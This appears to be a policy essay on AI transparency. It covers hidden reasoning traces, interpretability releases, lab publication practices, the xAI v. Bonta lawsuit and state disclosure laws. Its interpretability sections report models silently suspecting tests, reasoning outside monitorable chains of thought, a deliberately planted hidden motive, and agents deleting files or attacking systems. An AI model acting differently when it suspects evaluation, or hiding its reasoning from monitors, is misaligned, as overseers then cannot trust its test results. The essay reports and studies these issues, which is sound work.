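Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hide their models' raw reasoning from ordinary users. Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, quotes researchers who extracted it from all three companies' models and say developers hide it to protect intellectual property and limit leaks. The researchers also found hazardous information in the reasoning behind some safe refusals, which gives companies a reason besides competition not to show it to everyone. Outside evaluators see it by arrangement, as METR did for its four-company report.

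O'Shei argues that hiding a model's reasoning should not become normal, because customers who run agents need the reasoning to trace what went wrong, and it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A developer can run its own monitor over the hidden text, but the developer knows less than the customer about what the agent was supposed to be doing. For example, an agent's decision to delete old files may look sensible to anyone who doesn't know that those files are the only copy.

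Safety researchers want the reasoning text for much the same reason. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes chains of thought as informative about behaviour such as deception, but calls relying on them fully a brittle strategy. Chains of thought have since become less informative in at least two important models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

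The public learned from the press about one technique that may matter here. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. This is probably the leak that the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI denied. A model's architecture is an ordinary trade secret, but whether the model thinks in readable text is also a safety finding. OpenAI could publish the drop in monitorability without publishing the design, but readers then couldn't judge whether the next model will be even harder to monitor.

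### What an interpretability tool consists of

If a model's written reasoning reveals less, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a reply. Interpretability tools turn those numbers into something a person can understand. To use one, a researcher needs a method, code that implements it, usually some trained components, and the model's weights.

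Outsiders tend to overlook the trained components of interpretability tools. A common one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a short list of "features" drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. For instance, Google DeepMind has found a feature in its Gemma models that responds to online scams and fraudulent emails. Researchers build the dictionary by running a lot of text through one particular model. They cannot apply a dictionary made for Gemma to Claude, because the same numbers represent different things in the two models.

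Outside researchers would need Claude's activations to build a dictionary for it, and to get those they would need the model's weights or Anthropic's help. Customers receive only text. Even if Anthropic publishes a method and all its code, nobody outside the company can repeat its work on Claude without that access or help. Researchers can try the method on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If it works there, they have reason to trust the method, but they have not checked Anthropic's claim about Claude.

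### What the developers have released

The large releases since spring 2025 are Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), OpenAI's sparse circuits, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). All four are useful to outsiders, but none lets them inspect a leading commercial model.

| Release | What outsiders got | Models it covers | What stayed inside |
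|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing (May 2025) | Code and an online viewer | Open models, at first including Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b | The means to trace Claude |
| Sparse circuits (November 2025) | Model weights, finished circuits and code for viewing them | Small models built for the research | The weights of OpenAI's leading products |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Trained components for every layer | All ten versions of Gemma 3 | An equivalent for Gemini |
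| Natural language autoencoders (May 2026) | Training code, trained components and a demonstration | Several open models | The components that read Claude |

Anthropic's circuit-tracing library draws an attribution graph, a partial map of the internal steps that led a model to a particular output. Researchers can test this explanation by changing a feature on the map and checking whether the output changes as expected. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed the library, and an outside group, Decode Research, connected it to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models. The graphs for Gemma depend on transcoders, trained components that imitate part of a layer's computation. Google, a competitor of Anthropic, had trained these transcoders and shared them in its first Gemma Scope release in 2024.

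With Gemma Scope 2, Google released trained interpretability tools, the most expensive part of inspecting a model. They cover five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat-tuned version. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists sparse autoencoders for three places in every layer, as well as transcoders. To produce them, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, which few universities could afford. Because Gemma's weights are also public, outsiders can carry out the whole analysis themselves, including studies of jailbreaks and of differences between what a model writes and what it computes.

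The release probably did little harm to Google's competitive position. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team had already given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Earlier that month, Smith and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. The tools can still be valuable to people with less computing power, but a developer's willingness to share them is weak evidence of how it would treat a technique that it regarded as an advantage.

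OpenAI built models that are easier to understand in the first place. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI forced most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections, and then removed everything a model did not need for a given simple task. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to draw. It recorded the opening mark, looked back for it at the end of the string, and copied it. The circuit could do the task on its own, and the model failed at the task when the researchers deleted those few connections.

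The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), came with the weights and circuits for all the sparse models in its experiments. Outsiders can therefore check all of its results, whereas they can't fully check other companies' results on their commercial models. The researchers included Leo Gao and Jacob Coxon, whose views on OpenAI's publishing and on the industry's recklessness came up earlier. In a forum post of the same name, the team says that such models are extremely expensive to train and run, so the method will probably never produce a leading model directly. OpenAI could be completely open about these models because they were not commercial products. The paper also reports preliminary attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. If those succeed on a commercial model, OpenAI will face the same choice about disclosure as its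 rivals. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which was not part of OpenAI's announcement, has since tested whether individual weights in such models have a meaning that holds across all the training text.

### Reading Claude's unspoken suspicions

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate activations, the numbers a model computes internally, into sentences. One copy of a model receives an activation and writes an explanation. A second copy receives only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards explanations that allow a close reconstruction, on the theory that an explanation must contain the right information if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it.

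Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as delete important files, the explanations showed signs that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on. This affects how to interpret reassuring test results in system cards, since a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

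Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and gave it to an automated auditor. With the new tool, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that had caused it. With other tools, it did so in less than 3%.

Outsiders received training code and finished autoencoders for other companies' models. A commenter in instagraham's Hacker News thread, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, listed the models as Qwen 2.5, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.3, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Neuronpedia hosts the demonstration, and Lin and Chanin (2026) used its launch to invite contributions in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. Anthropic warns that the method makes things up, sometimes describing words that never appeared in the conversation, and that false statements about a model's reasoning are harder to catch. Researchers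 can now measure how often this happens with Llama, but the rate may be different for Claude, so they must take Anthropic's word for the 16% and 26% figures.

The amount of computation required limits the method's use even inside the company. The tool generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, explaining one activation for every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take three million tokens. Anthropic calls this impractical for large-scale monitoring.

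Lindsey wrote in an update on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety soon, including catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and investigating real incidents. That seems the right use of the team's time. But investigating what Claude was computing when it attacked a real system requires Claude's activations, so outsiders will be able to repeat less of this work than of the older research on general methods.

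### Publication review at Google DeepMind

Companies also decide whether to publish research at all. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report, which cited seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had made publishing harder. It reportedly held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Those papers describe the design that most language models now use.

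A six-month delay mostly protects a lead, but other practices described in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* look more like protecting a reputation. The article relays researchers' claims that the company held back work showing Google's models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The second claim is odd, because publishing a competitor's weakness reveals little about Google. The company may have wanted to avoid looking petty or getting the same treatment in return. If it did not tell OpenAI privately either, the weakness stayed in a product that many people were using.

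Nicholas Carlini, who studies security flaws in machine learning, had left Google DeepMind a few weeks before the article appeared. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) says that getting papers approved had become much harder during his seven years there, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules. He blamed the leadership but kept the details of his complaints private. His account, given under his own name, supports the newspaper's main point. Counting published papers would have missed the problem, because from outside he seemed to be publishing normally.

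Despite the restrictions, Gemma Scope 2, a very large safety release, came out eight months later. A review process like the one the newspaper described would hold back research that embarrasses the company or helps a rival, but let tools for Gemma through.

### How much safety research stays internal

Nobody outside the companies knows how much safety research they keep to themselves. The fullest collection of evidence, *On closed-door AI safety research*, consists mainly of remarks by a few current and former employees. It expresses confidence that the leading developers keep some safety research internal, but much less about their reasons, and describes itself as speculative in places.

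Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work and should do more to get it out. He and Gao, who said that OpenAI published most of its research on extinction-level risk, could both be right. French-Owen was describing a large body of work that focused on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and manipulation of the model by malicious text, and Gao may have meant other work. Another former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, had mostly been free to publish, but OpenAI has since disbanded that team.

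One prominent Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish and weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort. Carlini also got the impression, from more than 20 hours of conversations before he joined, that Anthropic kept its methods for building products private but did not think safety should be a competitive advantage. He added that he did not completely trust any company and might have received assurances that others would not get. All three chose to work at Anthropic, and their statements describe intentions more than results.

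### Three reasons for holding work back

A developer may say that a safety technique would also make models more capable. Exact reasoning is the clearest case, because OpenAI's student models learned more from it. Interpretability is a mixed case. Anthropic used its autoencoders to find the training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages, which was as much a product fix as a safety measure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, is a cautionary example from the past. Researchers developed it to align models with human wishes, and it helped make chatbots profitable.

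But Anthropic released the autoencoder method after using it to repair a product, so the company evidently did not think a modest commercial benefit justified secrecy. A developer that says a technique is too useful to publish, but uses it in its own products, is at least partly protecting its lead. If it also keeps the technique out of its products, it may really be trying to slow a dangerous race.

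Developers can also object that publication would reveal how they build their models. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites interviews in which people in the self-driving car industry made a similar objection to sharing crash data. The objection is sound for trained components. A sparse autoencoder has to accept activations of the length the model produces, and a complete set has components for every layer, so a set for Claude would reveal its activation length and number of layers even to someone who never looked at the features. The objection is much weaker for the method and weaker still for results, since Anthropic could publish its 16% without revealing anything about how Claude is built.

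The time it takes to write up research is probably the most common reason findings go unpublished, but companies can reduce it by lowering their standard for write-ups. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team shares minor points that it will probably never turn into papers, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Lack of time doesn't explain embargoes, which delay papers that researchers have already written.

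*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a developer might also keep quiet about a safety technique that works but costs too much to use, so that critics do not ask why it isn't using it. A company would be unlikely to state this motive. The autoencoders are a small counterexample, because Anthropic published both the method and the reason it could not run the method everywhere.

### What publishing brings in return

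Publishing also helps a company recruit. Carlini, an experienced security researcher, left Google for Anthropic partly because he believed Anthropic would let him publish and Google would not. Useful papers also improve a developer's reputation for safety, but a company that wants customers to see it as the only safe choice can't give away whatever makes it safer.

Outsiders check published methods and find their limits. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied Anthropic's technique to a mechanism researchers already understood, so they could compare the technique's output with the known answer. Outsiders also extend the tools. Lin (2025) reported in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that by August 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, the research group EleutherAI and Decode had written a joint account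 of circuit tracing and its open problems. Neuronpedia had added Qwen3 4B, a Chinese open model, to the models that anyone could trace.

A developer can have nearly all these benefits while keeping its commercial models closed, so it has little selfish reason to share more. Outsiders could still check more than they do now without receiving any weights. For example, a university team could choose 500 conversations and ask Anthropic to run its autoencoders on them and return the explanations. Those explanations would be of little use to someone trying to copy Claude, but the team could use them to estimate for itself how often Claude's activations represent a conversation as a possible test. The team would have to trust Anthropic to return the output unaltered. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes giving outside researchers the full text of a model's written reasoning, possibly under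 a confidentiality agreement between a university and the company.

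## xAI v. Bonta: whether a state can force a trade secret into the open

In all of these cases, developers chose how much to share. California's AB 2013 takes away part of that choice by requiring AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, with no exception for trade secrets. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the state from enforcing the law. The case is about training data, but a law requiring companies to publish the results of dangerous capability tests would face the same constitutional objections.

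### What AB 2013 requires

The governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, released since the start of 2022. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers 12 topics. These include the data's sources or owners, how the data serves the system's purpose, the approximate number and types of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The summary must also say whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, when it was collected and first used, and whether any of it is synthetic. Systems used only for security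 or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to federal bodies.

AB 2013 does not specify how detailed a summary must be. OpenAI's summary describes its data in broad groups, such as public material and data from partners. The law sets no penalty of its own, but according to a legislative analysis, the state would likely enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

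Some of this information affects how far people can trust a safety finding. Hattingh points out that knowing where a model's training data came from helps outsiders judge whether someone could have planted text that makes the model behave unsafely in certain circumstances. It also helps them judge whether the model saw test questions during training.

### xAI's three claims

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that it says reveals no secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order stopping the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three claims.

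- **Taking of property:** The sources and sizes of xAI's datasets and its cleaning methods are trade secrets. A rival that learned them would quickly acquire whatever data it lacked. California would destroy this property without paying for it.
- **Compelled speech:** The First Amendment protects a company's decision not to speak, even about facts. Consumers want to know how well a model works, so the disclosures would mostly help competitors.
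- **Vagueness:** The law doesn't define "dataset" or "high-level", so xAI cannot tell whether it must write 100 words or 100 pages.

xAI's vagueness claim weakens its property claim, because it is hard to show that the law requires disclosing a trade secret if nobody can tell how much detail the law requires.

### Outright and regulatory takings

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, and the rule also binds the states. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this rule can protect trade secrets.

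The government commits a *per se*, or outright, taking when it seizes or occupies property or gives other people access to it, and it must then compensate the owner, however good its reasons. xAI relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had committed such a taking by letting union organisers onto farms. xAI argues that a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out, so a law that makes the owner publish it takes the whole property.

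In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but a rule interferes with it so much that the government has to pay. Courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let New York City stop an office tower from going up above Grand Central Terminal:

- **Economic harm:** how much value the owner loses.
- **Character of the government action:** what the government is doing, and for what public purpose.
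- **Reasonable investment-backed expectation:** whether the owner spent money in the reasonable belief that the law would protect the property.

Hattingh knows of nobody who has won an outright takings claim over a trade secret. One difficulty is that publication destroys the secret instead of transferring it to a new owner. Another is that the Court in *Monsanto* decided the case on the owner's expectations, although it also called the right to exclude others central to a trade secret, as xAI emphasises.

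### Monsanto's data, period by period

To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the federal government and submit data on its health and environmental effects. Monsanto had spent millions of dollars producing such data. In 1978 Congress changed the pesticide statute to let the Environmental Protection Agency publish much of this data, and Monsanto sued. The Supreme Court's ruling depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

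| Date of submission | What the pesticide statute provided | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about publication or secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the agency could not publish data that qualified | Yes, unless the government paid |
| From 1 October 1978 | The agency could publish health and safety data, though manufacturing processes generally stayed secret | No |

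In the first period, another federal law made it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. The Court held that this law restrained officials but did not guarantee companies confidentiality. The public had long worried about pesticides and the government had long regulated them, so Monsanto should have known that the government might publish the data.

In the second period, the government explicitly guaranteed secrecy, and Monsanto relied on the guarantee. The Court considered this so important that it settled the question without fully weighing the other two factors. In the third period, Monsanto knew that the agency could publish its data but submitted it anyway because it wanted to sell the product. The Court allowed the government to make possible publication a condition of selling the product, as long as the condition was rationally related to a legitimate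 public interest.

If Monsanto had submitted equally valuable studies of a weedkiller's effects on rats in 1970, 1975 and 1980, it could have claimed compensation only for the publication of the 1975 study.

### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the ingredients in each cigarette brand, in order of weight. The state could publish the lists if it concluded that doing so could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the companies, even though Massachusetts had never promised to keep the lists secret. The reasoning applied to Monsanto's earliest data might have led to the opposite result.

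The lead opinion found that the companies did not need an explicit promise, because they had long guarded their recipes closely and the state's own trade secret law had protected such recipes. It called the economic harm "potentially tremendous" because the lists would make a brand much easier to copy. It also said that a state should have to show more than a possible benefit before completely destroying a valuable secret.

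Massachusetts argued that the companies had accepted disclosure as a condition of selling cigarettes in the state, much as Monsanto had accepted it as a condition of registration. The lead opinion rejected the comparison because letting a company sell a lawful product is not a special benefit that a state can exchange for the company's secrets.

xAI's position resembles that of the tobacco companies, because it needs no licence to offer Grok to Californians and nobody promised it secrecy. But the Massachusetts law required a full list of ingredients for each brand, while AB 2013 asks for a summary. *Reilly* also does not bind courts in California, which belongs to the Ninth Circuit.

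### The March 2026 ruling

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. He agreed that xAI could sue, because it had disclosed little and the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win any of its three claims, according to PPC Land (2026).

The judge accepted that datasets, and details about them, could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI's takings claim relied on "generalized, abstract pleading", according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). PPC Land reports that xAI's complaint conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets but argued that the differences matter. The complaint did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A company can't describe a secret in a public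 complaint without losing it, but courts can receive such details under seal. Because xAI had not identified a secret, the judge did not need to decide whether publication would be an outright or a regulatory taking.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. When a law makes a company tell the public something, courts in the Ninth Circuit generally apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. They are more lenient if the law regulates commercial speech, such as information about a product. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people decide whether to use one AI model or another. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

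The judge found it hard to believe xAI's argument that no consumer could use information about training data, but he did not yet have enough evidence to decide whether California was demanding more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, which was not enough for an injunction because xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

In response to xAI's claim that the law was vague, the judge observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He did not decide whether the law covers systems a developer licenses from someone else, because xAI had not said it used any. With more evidence, xAI could still prove that it has a secret the law would expose, or that the law goes too far.

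### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. The company's opening brief in May called his ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. xAI argues that commercial speech means speech proposing a transaction, such as an advertisement, and that it has no economic motive to publish these summaries. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, and maintains its takings and vagueness claims. In its September reply, it said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

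California replied in July that the summaries are factual information about a product, and that xAI still had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish, Popular AI reports. Outside groups filed briefs supporting the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups compared the summaries to ingredient labels. They argue that a company's reluctance to speak can't decide the matter, because no drug maker has a commercial motive to advertise dangerous interactions. They ask for an easier test than Bernal's. Under that test, from *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require factual, uncontroversial product information if the rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for a relaxed standard.

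The groups point out that in February xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. The comparison helps both sides, because governments routinely require ingredient labels, but the tobacco companies in *Reilly* won protection for a list of ingredients.

xAI's main precedent on speech is the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which reversed a refusal to block a California law on social media companies' reports. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology distinguish that law because it made platforms reveal their opinions on politically contested kinds of content. AB 2013 mostly asks for facts, although a developer must also explain how its data serves the system's purpose.

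The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers still had to comply with AB 2013. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so xAI could lose it and still win the case later.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (2026) reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws. The speech claim threatens those laws more than the takings claim does. A legislature can avoid most takings claims by exempting trade secrets, as California's SB 53 does, but a company can still object to being made to speak at all.

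The Ninth Circuit may also uphold part of a disclosure law and block the rest. In November, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

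### An imagined law on dangerous capability results

Suppose a state passes a law in 2028 that requires developers to publish the results of every dangerous capability test they have run since 2026. For each test, they must give the score, the comparison score, an outline of the protocol and the method used to draw out the model's best performance. The law has no trade secret exemption. A developer sues over the invented biology test described earlier, in which people using its model averaged 64 and people without it averaged 41.

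**Economic harm** would depend on which part of the result the developer wanted to protect. The developer would struggle to show much loss from publishing the scores of 64 and 41 for a model already on sale, especially if competitors published similar scores. It would have a stronger case for protecting the score of an unreleased model, or an elicitation method that also improved its products. To avoid xAI's mistake, it would need to identify the method under seal and explain what a competitor would gain from it.

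**The character of the government action** would favour the state more than it does in xAI's case, because the law's purpose is to prevent mass deaths. But *Reilly* suggests that a court could want evidence that publication reduces the danger. The state could show, for example, that outside experts had found errors in published tests, or that hospitals and gene synthesis companies had used the results to prepare. A law that also required developers to publish the prompts and the model's answers could help attackers, and the state would struggle to defend it as a safety measure.

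**The developer's expectations** would depend mostly on when it ran the test. In 2029 it would have known the rule when it spent the money, but in 2026 it could argue, like the tobacco companies, that existing trade secret law protected the result. The state would answer that AI was already a subject of public concern and that new rules were predictable, as the Supreme Court said of pesticides. Hattingh argues similarly against xAI, citing the many products for which California already requires disclosure. The developer's best case would be a 2026 result given to a state agency under a written promise of secrecy, because that matches Monsanto's middle period.

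The state would therefore probably win on the scores and protocol outlines of tests run after the law passed, but could well lose on elicitation methods that predate it. A court that accepted xAI's outright takings theory, however, would ask only whether the information was a trade secret and whether the law made it public.

The developer could also object to compelled speech. A test score for a model on sale is factual product information, much like the summaries in AB 2013. If the model is used only inside the company, no customer is deciding whether to buy it, so the state would find it harder to call the score commercial speech. A law that made the developer say whether its model posed a catastrophic risk would also be more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge, because that is a judgment on which experts disagree.

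### Changing the terms of the imagined law

**A licence condition** would bring the law closer to the third period in *Monsanto*. The state would require developers to get a licence before selling a model above some level of danger. Publication would be one of the terms, so companies would know what they were giving up when they applied. The condition would be hard to apply to models already on sale, because their developers can no longer choose to stay out of the market. Hattingh makes the same point about AB 2013's reach back to 2022.

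However, a state cannot turn every sale into a special government benefit just by requiring a licence. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as such a benefit, and distinguished *Monsanto* because raisins are not dangerous pesticides. A licence limited to models that had crossed a danger threshold in testing would look more like pesticide registration than a licence covering every chatbot would.

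Disclosing only to a regulator would remove most of the takings problem if the regulator kept the material confidential and the state exempted it from public records law. Competitors would not see the elicitation method, so it would keep its value. The developer would have a claim if officials published the method after promising not to. The First Amendment would still apply, since the social media law in *X Corp.* also required companies to report to the state. The public would have to rely on the regulator's judgment, but the regulator, unlike METR, would have legal power to demand the file.

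The state could lawfully take the secret for a public purpose if it paid compensation. The Supreme Court also held in *Monsanto* that an owner who can claim payment afterwards cannot get an injunction to stop the taking. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), it repeated that injunctions are generally unavailable where owners can sue for compensation, as they can in nearly every state. This weakens xAI's argument that it needs an injunction because AB 2013 provides no way to pay it, though payment would not resolve its speech claim.

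Compensation would also make the state consider which details it needs. If the developer proved that its elicitation method had lost $10 million in value, the state would owe about that much for publishing it. Publishing the two scores would probably cost little or nothing. A legislature with a limited budget would ask for the scores and a general description of the method, and let the company keep the details.

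Legislatures that want the option of publishing such results later should be careful what they promise now. Under a law that lets companies keep trade secrets out of their reports, developers may expect secrecy for the tests they run while it is in force. If a later legislature repealed the exemption and demanded those results, the developers would compare their position to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. An exemption is not necessarily a guarantee of secrecy, and a legislature could further weaken the developers' argument by stating in the original law that it may require publication in future.

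## State and EU laws: disclosure duties with room for redaction

California's training data law is unusual because it has no exception for trade secrets. Laws aimed at catastrophic risk generally let developers withhold some information from the public, which protects those laws against the kind of takings claim xAI raised. How much the public learns depends on who can read the unredacted text and whether anyone can challenge a redaction.

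### What SB 53 makes public

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

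Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. For smaller developers, this can be a short list of facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can publish this information in a system card.

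The Act doesn't define "summaries". A developer could write that it had tested a model for biological and hacking risks, found it below its thresholds, and used one outside evaluator. A court might consider that too thin, but the text does not clearly rule it out. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to digests collected by CalMatters. The legislature dropped that phrase in September 2025, when it replaced the testing protocol with a framework describing how a company "approaches" each topic.

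The ban on false statements gives the summaries some legal force. A large developer may not materially mislead the public about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its own framework, unless its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company can therefore publish a brief summary, but it takes a legal risk if the missing detail makes the summary misleading.

### What goes only to the state

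Some information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services but not to the public. A large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The transparency report is due only when a company releases a model, so this confidential summary may be the only account of risks that the law requires for a model that stays inside the company. Evidence that AI is speeding up a company's own research could reach the state this way, if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk.

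Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The office's reporting form covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too.

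The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises the details of incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers. If the office reviewed two incidents in a year, it could say almost nothing about either without identifying the company.

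California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any new limit on access to public records. The justification in SB 53 is that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and it doesn't mention trade secrets. That reason mostly disappears once the company has repaired the flaw and the incident is over, but the exemption has no end date.

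### The redaction clause

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 when redaction is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

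On paper, SB 53 restricts redactions more than the terms on which Anthropic gave METR access, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Under SB 53, a company may not redact information merely because it is embarrassing, or because it is commercially sensitive, unless it qualifies as a trade secret.

The Act's limits on redaction are hard to enforce. The developer does not have to send the unredacted text to anyone, and the Act gives no official an express right to request it or a procedure for contesting a redaction. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it publishes a document that doesn't comply, and could presumably demand the hidden text in that lawsuit, since the developer must keep it for five years. But the Attorney General would first have to suspect that a redaction was improper based on the company's own description of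 it.

SB 53's requirement to justify redactions also applies only when a company has written something and then removed it. A developer that publishes four pages with no redactions has nothing to justify, even if it has told readers less than one that publishes a 40-page report with six redactions and a reason for each. The requirement is also limited to documents that the developer itself publishes. METR published its November assessment of Anthropic, so the redactions in it, which were some of the most important of 2026, were probably outside the Act.

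### New York and Illinois

California and New York were the first states to impose disclosure duties on developers of the most advanced models, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note in a comparison for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Officials will hear about incidents sooner under the shorter deadline, but the first report will often be incomplete.

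New York amended the Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The version that Hattingh examined in September 2025 let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request the unredacted safety protocol, but it did not require them to do so or specify what they could do if they disagreed with a redaction. It also set much higher penalties than California's, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group.

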